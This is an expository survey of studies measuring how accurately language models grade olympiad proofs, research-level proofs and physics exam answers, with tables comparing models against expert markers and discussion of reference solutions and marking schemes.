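When grading these solutions blind, o3 was off by an average of 1.4 marks out of 7 (20.2%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.1 marks. Giving every solution 1 mark would produce an average error of about 3 marks. Gemini Deep Think had the smallest error, 1.3 marks, but chose the right category only 50.2% of the time, even though it could write gold-medal proofs.

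### Errors planted on purpose

In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues published a harder test, Trojan-Bench, which uses the same six USAMO problems as *Proof or Bluff?*. For each correct solution they started with, they picked a target mark at random, worked out which deductions in the marking scheme would produce it, and wrote matching errors into the proof. An error in a fundamental step also lost points on later criteria that relied on that step.

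The 48 finished solutions contain 71 planted errors, including 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 8 calculation mistakes. Two experts marked every solution independently, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one mark for each.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 14 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Each was tested both "blind" and in a "full" setting, with a reference solution and the marking scheme. The results below use the average of 16 readings, rounded to a whole mark. The DeepSeek and Claude rows are for the versions with extended reasoning.

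| Grader | QWK, full | QWK, blind | Score bias, full | Score bias, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | +0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | +0.98 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 | +1.17 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | 0.39 | +1.33 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | +1.50 | −0.08 |
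| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | +1.92 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | +2.92 | +1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.81 |

Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the full material, and the best blind result was 0.53. On a single reading, the best model came within one mark of the agreed score on 71% of solutions, while the two experts came within one mark of each other on 85%.

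The gap between models and experts is probably wider than the difference between 0.69 and 0.76. The experts' figure measures how well two experts' marks agreed before they discussed them, but the models' figures measure agreement with the mark the experts settled on afterwards, which should contain fewer mistakes. Each expert would probably have matched that final mark better than they matched the other expert.

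The reference solution and marking scheme helped most graders put solutions in the right order, but they also made graders more generous. Using the most frequent of 16 marks, the average QWK over the 14 models was 0.41 in the full setting and 0.33 in the blind one. The mean absolute error hardly changed (1.99 marks against 2.00). The average score bias, however, went from 1.48 marks too high with the material to 0.51 too low without it. (One appendix describes these biases with the signs reversed, but the tables of individual results settle the matter.)

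The extra material made some of the weaker graders less accurate. Experts gave one solution a 0. In the blind setting, Qwen3-8B called this solution fundamentally flawed and gave it 0.85 on average, but with the marking scheme the average rose to 5.75. The scheme offers points for showing that a certain graph is connected and planar. Qwen3-8B awarded those points because the solution claimed to have shown both, although the model had rejected the same claims as invalid in the blind setting.

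### What can 48 solutions show?

A sample of 48 is enough to show that GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B grade this material poorly, but too small to show that the best model is worse than an expert. If QWK behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.81 for the best model's 0.69 and 0.61 to 0.86 for the experts' 0.76.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the 48 solutions aren't independent. There are about eight for each problem, so a grader that misapplies one marking scheme can get the whole group wrong. The 0.69 is also the best of many noisy results from different combinations of model and averaging method, so it is probably partly due to luck.

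The order of the leading models is unreliable. Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 deliberately flawed solutions to problems from four competitions, using the mark each solution was meant to earn as the reference. On these solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell from 0.69 to 0.59 and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.65 to 0.77, which reversed their order.

The comparison between full and blind grading is more reliable, since the same models marked the same solutions both ways, but it still covers only six problems. The study is from October 2026, but its newest graders date from the spring, so the strongest models at the end of the year may have reached expert level. The same paper's MABGrader, a more elaborate procedure that uses repeated calls, raised the scores of several of these older models, but none scored above 0.70.

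### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

Luong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between model and expert grades averaged over 30 problems, whereas Ospanov and colleagues found a QWK below 0.70 for marks on single solutions. Most of the difference comes from comparing averages in one study and individual marks in the other.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. On a single reading in the full setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors on Trojan-Bench had a standard deviation of about 2.0 marks around its average bias. Suppose a grader with errors of that size marked n problems for each solver, and that the errors were independent. If the solvers' true averages have a standard deviation of s, the expected correlation is

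r = s / √(s² + 2.0²/n).

In the study by Luong and colleagues, n was 30 and s was about 1.6 marks on the basic problems and 1.2 on the advanced ones. The formula gives correlations of 0.98 and 0.95, slightly above the 0.96 and 0.93 they observed. A grader no more accurate than the best ones on Trojan-Bench could therefore have produced these correlations. Real errors are probably not independent, since a grader that favors one solver's style will tend to do so across problems, which would lower the correlation slightly.

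The two studies got similar results for blind grading of single solutions. o3 was off by 1.4 marks on average on IMO-GradingBench, and the best single-reading result on Trojan-Bench was 1.5. The models and scales differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

The errors also differ. An AI system that can't solve a problem often leaves obvious signs, such as checking two small cases and claiming that the pattern holds in general. On Trojan-Bench, the proof around a planted error is almost entirely correct. A grader with the reference solution could in principle find the changed step by comparing the two texts line by line, so it is surprising that the models still missed so many errors. But planted errors may not resemble solvers' mistakes, and a grader could do badly on one kind and well on the other.

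Partial credit explains some of the remaining difference. ProofAutoGrader can give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so it mainly judges whether a solution is essentially right, which is close to pass or fail. Trojan-Bench requires graders to tell a 3 from a 4, and human experts also agree less often on that distinction than on pass or fail.

### Proofs at research level

Research problems rarely come with a marking scheme, and few people are qualified to mark the answers. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading scheme, and *First Proof* (2026) states that assessment "must at present be done by a human expert".

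*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, held in June, which resembled journal review. Thirty specialists met at Harvard to judge 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten problems. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and an editorial board turned their reports into a single verdict. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

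Many borderline cases depended on whether an error was minor. The organisers told referees to treat an error as minor if they were so confident that a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. They also ruled that bad writing or missing citations alone could not lower the grade of a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions".

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Some verdicts remained borderline, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best system's score as "six or seven". That system's developers count six in *ProofCouncil* (2026). On a ten-problem test, one borderline verdict changes the score by ten percentage points, whether a person or a model grades it.

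The referees' reports also show why such proofs are hard to grade. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI systems often worked out routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. A grader that rewards detail would focus on the wrong steps, and one that can't open the cited paper can't check the citation.

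Scores in the third round, published in October 2026, ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. A wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this scoring makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. Because the problems and the scoring both changed, results from the two rounds shouldn't be pooled.

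### Can a newer model find what the referees found?

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the June reports into a test for model graders. They excluded one system whose proofs contained too many errors. From the rest, they kept only solutions that every referee had called essentially flawless or every referee had sent back for major revisions. This left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones containing 24 distinct errors.

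GPT-5.5 then read each proof, with web search for checking citations, and listed the errors it found. A listed error counted as a match only if it agreed with a referee's objection in both location and substance. In a single direct reading, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors the referees had identified, or about 13 of the 24. About a quarter of its objections matched nothing in the referees' reports. Repeated readings barely helped, which suggests it kept overlooking the same errors.

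A more structured method did somewhat better. GPT-5.5 first rewrote the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and checked each module separately. On an olympiad problem, this exposed an error in a solution that proved a set couldn't contain both d and −d, but later used that result as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. On the First Proof solutions, the method found 66% of the errors in one pass, with about the same share of unmatched objections. The improvement amounts to about three more errors found, too few to be sure that the method is better.

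These figures are rough for other reasons too. Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to extract the errors from the referees' reports and to decide which of its own objections matched them. They counted every unmatched objection as a false alarm, although referees working through difficult proofs in two days may have missed some real errors. Three correct proofs are also too few to show much about how often the model would reject good work. Because the other 13 proofs were incorrect, a grader that failed all 16 would get 81% of the verdicts right.

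The same team's larger tests used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, it found around 90% of the incorrect steps after eight readings. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, it missed roughly 40% of those mistakes after eight readings and raised several objections per paper that didn't match them. Some of those objections may be valid, since the authors had listed only the errors they knew about and chose to mention.

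For now, teams that use a model to score research mathematics sometimes check only the result. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes Ansatz, a system that attempted the third First Proof round outside the official evaluation. A second language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers, and the paper warns that these grades are "not proof reviews".

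## How well do model graders agree with examiners on physics answers and student exams?

Physics exam questions are usually easier to grade than olympiad proofs, because most have a definite answer and each part carries only a few marks. Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark 1,922 typed answers to physics questions. Of these, 771 were answers to Durham University exam questions set between 2018 and 2022, in modules ranging from foundation physics to theoretical astrophysics. The other 1,151 were answers to questions from English school exams (GCSE and A-level) and university textbooks.

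Durham doesn't release its exam solutions, so the models marked those answers blind. The reference marks came from the 22 examiners who had set the questions. For the school and textbook questions, the models graded every answer both blind and with the official solution, and the reference was the majority mark of three human markers. In the table, "error" is the mean absolute error as a fraction of the marks available, and "rank" is the Spearman correlation with the human marks.

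| Grader | Exams, blind: error | Rank | School and textbook, blind: error | Rank | School and textbook, with solution: error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.202 | 0.690 | 0.120 | 0.820 | 0.065 | 0.885 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.218 | 0.634 | 0.092 | 0.845 | 0.070 | 0.873 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.226 | 0.646 | 0.131 | 0.803 | 0.083 | 0.863 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.226 | 0.640 | 0.112 | 0.821 | 0.101 | 0.828 |
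| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.250 | 0.606 | 0.185 | 0.724 | 0.112 | 0.817 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.216 | 0.696 | 0.127 | 0.849 | 0.083 | 0.885 |

An error of 0.2 is one mark on a five-mark question. All five models did much better than a grader that gave every answer full marks, which would have an error of 0.48 on the exams and 0.38 on the other questions. The average of the five models' marks matched the best model on ranking but had a larger error.

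Even without solutions, the models did better on the school and textbook questions than on the exams. Most of Durham's exam questions are worth three to six marks and need longer derivations than the other questions, which are short. Each exam answer also had only one human marker, so some disagreements may be due to the examiner's mistakes.

No model quite matched the human markers on the school and textbook questions, even when given the solution. The humans' marks differed from the majority mark by 0.051 on average. This comparison slightly favours the humans, because each human's own mark helped decide the majority. A fourth marker whose mark didn't count towards the majority would probably have had a larger error, perhaps close to Claude's 0.065.

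On 13 of these questions, all five models, grading without the official solution, gave full marks to an answer that the humans had given zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer included the weight of the water, about 4.2 million newtons, but left out the air pressing down on it, which brings the total to 28 million. When the models had the official solution, such cases fell to 2, but cases where all five gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks rose from 9 to 12. These wrong zeros often involved rounding or estimates. For example, the models rejected 9.361 yards because the expected answer was 9.4.

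Language models, not students, wrote all of these answers. GPT-3.5 wrote all 1,151 answers to the school and textbook questions and 355 of the exam answers, and GPT-4 wrote the other 416 exam answers. Students make different mistakes and explain themselves less fluently, so Yeadon and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well the models would grade real student work. This bound may be too low, because the models had to return a mark without writing out any reasoning. In a pilot test, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason first reduced its error.

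### Older and newer graders on the same solutions

Another set of AI-written answers shows that graders have improved. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) used 54 solutions by GPT-4o to 18 university questions on mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. Six models graded the solutions in March 2025, and four newer models graded them in January 2026.

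Most of the older models gave high marks to almost everything. Even with a marking scheme, GPT-4o would have given about 83% to a solution that human markers gave 20%, judging by the lines the researchers fitted to the results. Of the newer models, GPT-5.1 would have given the same solution about 44%, Gemini 3 Pro about 28% and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 21%. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest average error, 7.6 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.92 with the human marks. The best of the older graders, o3-mini, had an error of 11.3 points and a correlation of 0.84.

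Some of this improvement may have come from having the newer models mark one solution at a time. The older models marked three solutions to a question in one call, so the first solution could influence the marks for the others.

The older models also graded the solutions without the marking scheme. The correlation with human marks fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for o3-mini and from 0.71 to 0.59 for GPT-4o. It rose for the other four models, for example from 0.62 to 0.83 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.46 to 0.71 for o1. Donaldson and colleagues concluded that grading without a scheme was much less reliable and dropped it from later tests, but their correlations don't support that conclusion.

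### Essays and plots

Yeadon and colleagues also tested physics essays, on which their five human markers had barely agreed. Grading blind, the models were much harsher than the humans, averaging 52.4 marks out of 100 against 66.3. The models' mean absolute errors ranged from 9.6 marks for Grok 4.1 to 25.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Giving the models the human markers' guidance raised their average only to 53.6.

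With or without that guidance, no model's ranking of the essays clearly agreed with the human ranking, but the human markers disagreed so much that this is weak evidence about the models. Some of the essays were AI-written. Human markers gave these almost the same average mark as the others (66.4 and 66.2), while the models tended to mark them lower. The models therefore showed no sign of favouring AI writing, although that may not hold for derivations.

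Agreement was much better on scientific plots. Three models that accept images marked 1,400 plots from a laboratory-skills module, each out of 5. Their rank correlations with the human marks were 0.84 for GPT-5.2, 0.88 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.5. Each submission contained 14 plots, worth 70 marks in total. Gemini's totals were off by 4.2 marks on average, which is within the 2.4 to 5.2 marks by which pairs of human markers differed. Claude's ranking was closer to the human one than Gemini's, but its totals had a larger average error of 6.6 marks.

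These correlations are inflated because the collection mixed student submissions averaging 64.3 marks with AI-written ones averaging 40.7. Based on the published averages and spread, a grader that could only tell the two groups apart would have a correlation of about 0.77 with the human totals. The models also saw the notebook that led up to each plot, which gave them context for judging it.

### Handwritten exams

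Students usually write physics exams by hand, which used to make them much harder for models to grade. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024) used GPT-4 to grade the work of 252 students at ETH Zurich. Software first converted the scanned pages into text, and this step caused the most trouble. The software sometimes transcribed crossed-out working as part of the answer. One version of the process misread every final result in a fairly legible solution.

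GPT-4 then graded the text versions, usually ten times each, and the researchers averaged the marks. The system was precise at identifying exams that deserved to pass, but those it placed below the pass mark still needed a human grader. It was less reliable on hand-drawn diagrams than on derivations.

By 2026, models could read the scanned pages directly. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had GPT-5.5 grade 10,364 pages by 416 people from three assessments:

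- a national theory exam in India's Physics Olympiad programme, with 350 candidates;
- the final olympiad selection camp, where 26 candidates each took two theory papers and three experimental ones;
- a university exam in quantum mechanics, with 40 students.

GPT-5.5 used the official marking schemes, which covered partial credit, common errors, alternative methods and errors carried forward. The researchers removed the examiners' marks and comments from the scans. The reference scores were the official ones, which a second examiner had checked and students had been able to question.

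The model graded everything twice. After the first round, the researchers studied the disagreements and rewrote the instructions. In the second round, the model had to work page by page and note where it found the evidence for each mark. It also received clearer criteria for three questions.

| Result | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with official total scores | 0.91–0.97 | 0.93–0.96 |
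| Average error in total score, national exam | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Average error in total score, quantum exam | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Official top 10 in the national exam also in the model's top 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Official top 50 in the national exam also in the model's top 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Members of the five-student olympiad team in the model's top five | 5 | 5 |
| Quantum course grades matched exactly | 26 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
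| Question parts given exactly the official mark | 63% | 70% |
| Question parts more than one mark out | 13% | 7% |

The model identified the same olympiad team as the examiners in both rounds, although it ranked the five students in a different order. Picking five of the 26 students at random would have a 1 in 65,780 chance of producing that team. The ranking combined five papers for each student, so errors could cancel. However, this is only one selection, and it was an easy one if the fifth student finished well ahead of the sixth.

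The national exam shows that a high correlation isn't enough to rank the best candidates reliably. In the first round, the model missed seven of the official top ten, probably because the leading scores were close together. A grader like this could help narrow 350 candidates to a shortlist of more than ten for human examiners to consider, but it shouldn't decide who makes the top ten.

The second-round results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Pathak and colleagues had revised GPT-5.5's instructions after studying disagreements on these same scripts, although the model didn't see the official marks or its own earlier scores. The researchers recommend confirming the improvement on an exam not used in the revision. The three questions with clearer criteria carried only about 3.6% of the marks, so most of the gain must have come from the other changes or from ordinary variation between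 runs.

One of the researchers' smaller tests also overstates the benefit of clearer criteria. For an 8-mark thermodynamics question, they regraded only the 72 answers with large first-round disagreements, and the average error fell from 38% to 17% of the available marks. Some of that fall would have happened without the clearer criteria, because answers chosen for unusually large errors tend to have smaller ones when regraded. A better test covered all 40 answers to a 3-mark quantum question, where clearer criteria reduced the average error from 1.1 marks to 0.4.

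### Do errors cancel in the total?

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a student's total, as they do in averages over many proofs. This helps explain why GPT-5.5's totals were off by an average of only 4.8% in the national exam and 3.8% in the quantum exam, even though its marks differed from the official ones on 30% of question parts in the second round.

In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested six model configurations on about 28 scripts from a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. Under a strict prompt, GPT-5.5 Thinking was off by an average of 2.29 marks per question and 15.96 marks on the exam total. Seven errors of 2.29 marks in the same direction would add up to 16.0, so almost none of the errors cancelled out.

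The researchers found the strict prompt too harsh, so they also tried a more liberal one that gave credit for valid ideas even when the notation or presentation was imperfect. Average errors fell for all six configurations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error in the totals, 8.0 marks, on an exam where the human totals spanned about 30 marks. No configuration matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of answers.

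The models also ranked the students poorly. The highest correlation with the human totals was 0.58, for Gemini 3.1 Pro under the strict prompt. It fell to 0.34 under the liberal prompt. With only 28 scripts, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.26 to 0.78 and −0.04 to 0.63, so the drop could be due to chance.

GPT-5.5 Thinking's marks correlated with the human marks at only about 0.45 under either prompt, although the same model had reached at least 0.91 on the Indian physics exams. The physics exams' detailed marking schemes and the second examiner's check of the official marks may explain some of the difference. Sapkota and Murshed didn't measure how reliable their human marks were, and they appear to have given the models whole batches of scripts at once, whereas Pathak's team had GPT-5.5 work page by page in the second round. Good agreement on one exam therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement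 on another, even with the same model.

### Partial credit

GPT-5.5 was much better at recognising completely right or wrong work than at choosing the exact mark for partly correct work. In the second round, Pathak and colleagues found that it gave full marks to 87% of the parts that had earned them and zero to 80% of the parts that had earned zero. When the examiners had given partial credit, the model also did so 86% of the time but matched their exact mark only 33% of the time.

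Part of this gap arises because partial credit can take more values than full or zero credit. A four-mark part graded in half-marks has seven possible values for partial credit, but only one for full credit and one for zero. When both the model and the examiners gave partial credit, their marks differed by an average of 0.72. Parts with partial credit carried 40% of the available marks.

Graders have the same difficulty when the handwriting is clear. Donaldson's team wrote out perfect and flawed solutions by hand, and the models that could read images directly made almost no errors on the perfect ones but much larger errors on the flawed ones. One flawed solution used 0.16 m for a distance given as 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip, carried the error forward and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1, reasoning that the wrong number invalidated the later results, though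 many examiners would probably agree with the model.

Human graders also find partly correct work difficult to mark, though the evidence from one physics exam is weaker than it looks. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four instructors and GPT-4o marked 20 handwritten answers in two batches of ten. In the first batch, the intraclass correlation among the instructors was 0.92 for the clearly strong and clearly weak answers but only 0.28 for those in the middle. The middle group had only three answers, and their average marks were fairly close together, which lowers this statistic even if the instructors disagree no more than usual.

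Adding GPT-4o's marks raised the overall intraclass correlation in this batch from 0.88 to 0.89. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o grades well, because four of the five sets of marks came from humans. GPT-4o gave full marks to six of the ten answers, but only one of those six got full marks from every instructor.

Much of the disagreement about partial credit for proofs concerns how serious an error is. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared o3-mini with graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants on 30 submissions to a five-part proof problem. For each part, graders chose the description in the marking scheme that best fitted the student's answer. The graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of the solutions 87% of the time, whereas o3-mini agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%.

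All the graders agreed on nearly every answer to the first part. On the last part, which depended on earlier ones, o3-mini matched either group of assistants only 33% of the time, although the assistants still agreed with each other 93% of the time. The model often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also lowered marks when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes when they used a different method from the instructor's.

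This harshness is surprising because o3-mini graded the 2025 USAMO proofs extremely generously. Correcting a model's marks using a bias measured on a different kind of work is therefore risky.

### Diagrams and experiments

Diagrams were a clear weakness of model graders in 2024. The grader used by Kortemeyer and colleagues couldn't process students' drawings, so it had to rely on another model's descriptions of them. For one temperature–entropy diagram, the description suggested that the axis labelled S might show distance and that the other might show intensity. That description was of little use for grading, however good the grader was at thermodynamics.

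GPT-5.5 could see the drawings, and this weakness had largely disappeared. The table shows its average error on the Indian exams, as a percentage of the marks available for each part.

| Type of question | Parts | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanations of concepts | 706 | 16.6% | 10.7% |
| Derivations | 2,876 | 11.4% | 9.1% |
| Diagrams | 1,082 | 10.6% | 7.7% |
| Numerical answers | 1,978 | 11.1% | 7.6% |
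| Experimental data and graphs | 416 | 9.3% | 6.6% |

In both rounds, the model's errors were slightly smaller on diagrams than on derivations, although its marks correlated slightly better with the official marks on derivations. The older finding that derivations are safer to grade than diagrams therefore no longer holds for this grader. The model made its largest errors on written explanations, and in the first round it gave them far too many marks.

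GPT-5.5 still gave marks to some plausible but incorrect drawings. One question asked for a thermodynamic cycle on a temperature–entropy diagram, with half a mark for the correct shape. In the first round, the model often gave that half-mark to sketches that curved the wrong way, even though it had a solution with the correct diagram. After Pathak and colleagues described the required curves in words, the model stopped doing so in the cases they had identified.

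The results for experimental work depend on how the errors are measured. In the second round, GPT-5.5 matched the official mark on 56% of experimental parts, compared with 75% of theory parts at the same selection camp, and it was more than one mark out on 14% of the experimental parts. However, experimental parts carried about 10 marks on average, while theory parts carried fewer than three. As a share of the available marks, the errors on experimental parts were the smallest of any type.

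Breaking the experimental parts into smaller judgements, such as the quality of a table or the slope of a fitted line, raised exact agreement to 77%. GPT-5.5 could usually recognise plotted points, fitted lines and reported values, but it had more trouble judging whether a student's data, fitted line, uncertainty and conclusion were consistent with one another.

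## Should the grader be given a reference solution or a marking scheme?

In blind grading, without a reference solution or marking scheme, a model must work out what a correct solution looks like and then decide how far the candidate got towards one. With a reference solution, it can skip most of the first step and compare the candidate's work with the reference. A marking scheme also sets how many points each step is worth, which a grader can't deduce from the mathematics or physics alone.

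Comparison can go wrong if the candidate uses another valid method. A candidate could solve the sliding-block problem with energy instead of forces. The block loses potential energy mg × 5 sin 30°, and friction removes 0.2mg cos 30° × 5 on the slope and 0.2mg × d on the floor, so d = 5(sin 30° − 0.2 cos 30°)/0.2 = 8.2 m. This solution is complete, but it uses no acceleration or speed. A grader that applied the seven-point scheme literally would find only three of its items: the normal force, the friction and the final answer.

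The reference can also be wrong, and then a grader that compares carefully will reject correct work.

### ProofBench and ProofGrader

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* contains the most thorough test of what a grader should be given. Its dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam, a North American university contest. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted every problem, and experts marked the 435 solutions from 0 to 7.

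Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem. The scheme for one USAMO problem about polynomials gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero and 2 for the lemma that finishes the proof. It also caps the score at 5 if the lemma is flawed. The experts rated about 85% of the schemes as reasonable and high-quality. They used the schemes as a guide and gave credit for other valid methods.

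Six models then graded the solutions with four sets of material. The table shows the mean absolute error in marks out of 7. The 95% margins range from about ±0.12 for the best results to ±0.26 for the worst.

| Grader | Reference and scheme | Scheme only | Reference only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
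| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

Every model did worst when grading blind, and most of the improvement came from the marking scheme. The reference solution alone barely helped DeepSeek-R1, while the scheme alone more than halved its error. Five of the six models did slightly better with the scheme alone than with both, although most of these differences are within the margins of error. Adding the reference to the scheme made every model more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 marks on average. This corrected o3's slight harshness, but most of the other models were already too generous and became more so.

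The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the material the grader is given. That conclusion depends on including GPT-4o, the oldest and weakest of the six models. Among the other five, the choice of model changes the error by at most 0.4 marks when the grader has both the reference solution and the marking scheme, while removing both adds at least 0.5 marks. DeepSeek-R1 with a scheme was more accurate than o3 without one.

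The wording of the instructions had a smaller effect. Flexible instructions, which allowed full credit for valid alternatives, worked best for o3 (an error of 0.96, against 1.10 for strict ones). Strict instructions worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 against 1.37). The researchers suggest that stronger models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. A simpler explanation is that strict instructions lowered all three models' average marks by 0.3 to 0.4, which helps a grader that marks too high and hurts one whose average was already right. Strict instructions also made all three slightly worse at ranking solutions to the same problem, so they probably didn't make the models read more carefully.

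More elaborate workflows made little difference. When the grader decided whether the proof was correct and listed its mistakes before choosing a score, o4-mini's error fell from 1.37 to 1.25, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Having a model criticise its own evaluation and then give a new verdict changed the error by at most about 0.05 marks.

The final system, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the reference, the scheme and the flexible instructions, and takes the median score. Its error is 0.93 marks, compared with an average of 0.98 for a single run, so almost all of its advantage over a blind o3 comes from the material it receives.

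The researchers also tested whether ProofGrader could pick the best of 16 proofs that o3 had written for each of 29 problems. The proofs it picked had an average expert mark of 4.14, close to the 4.62 it would have reached by always picking the best one. A version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect picked proofs averaging 2.48, partly because it could not rank proofs with the same label.

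### What does the marking scheme add?

Blind grading, without a reference solution or marking scheme, pulled scores towards the middle. On proofs that the experts had scored from 0 to 2, o3 gave 1.7 marks too many on average when grading blind. On proofs scored from 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 marks fewer than it did with the reference and scheme. In one extreme case, the blind grader described a Putnam solution as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With the reference and scheme, the same model identified that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the solution 1.

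The same pattern might explain why the full material made graders more generous on Trojan-Bench, where the flawed proofs are mostly correct.

Blind o3 also overrated solutions by 1.4 marks on problems that it couldn't solve. This is weak evidence that a blind grader has to solve the problem first, because other models also write mostly bad proofs for the problems that o3 can't solve. The comparison therefore largely repeats the one between good and bad proofs.

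Blind grading can be poor when most attempts fail. In a smaller test, two small models attempted 36 of the problems and earned an average of about 0.85 marks, with roughly 70% of their solutions getting 0. Giving every solution 0 without reading it would therefore produce an error of about 0.85. When o3 graded blind, its error was 1.76, about twice as large. With the reference solution and marking scheme, its error fell to 0.49.

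Some of the benefit of a marking scheme comes from giving the grader the same rules as the human markers. Replacing the original schemes with new ones raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.16 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new schemes and to 1.20 when o3 did. The error was 1.33 with only a reference solution, so the new schemes gave between a third and a half of the original schemes' benefit. Gemini had also written the originals, so the new schemes weren't necessarily worse, but they divided the points differently from the ones the experts had used.

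An exam grader should follow the examiners' rules. But if a study gives its grader the same marking scheme as its human markers, their agreement will probably overstate how well the grader would do with its own scheme.

### Deriving a scheme from reference solutions

Many problems have published solutions but no published marking scheme. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro derive a scheme from solutions posted on the Art of Problem Solving forum. The procedure has five steps, each a single call to the model:

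1. Group the reference solutions by approach.
2. Find the group most similar to the candidate's solution.
3. Break the matching reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide seven points among the main ideas and write rules for partial credit.
5. Look for errors in the candidate's solution, both directly and by finding contradictions with the reference, and then apply the scheme.

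The second step reduces the risk of penalising an unusual method, but only if somebody has posted a solution that uses it. The first, third and fourth steps don't depend on the candidate's solution, so their results can be reused for every attempt at the same problem.

Mahdavi's team also tried different ways of dividing the points. One version gave more points to ideas that are hard to think of. Another gave points for milestones, which are intermediate results, and accepted equivalent statements of them. Milestones address a weakness that the ProofBench experts had noticed in AI-written schemes, which tended to give partial credit only for steps along the official solution. On one olympiad problem, by contrast, the official scheme gave points according to how strong a bound the student proved, whatever the method.

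The researchers tested the procedure on two collections. The first has solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to 90 problems from IMO shortlists. Experts rated these solutions on a four-level scale, which the researchers converted to marks of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The second has AI solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO from MathArena, a site that tests models on recent competitions. The researchers removed most of the solutions with a mark of 0 from this second collection to balance it.

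| Grading method | MathArena: error | QWK | Shortlist: error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blind call | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Matching reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Derived scheme, basic version | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
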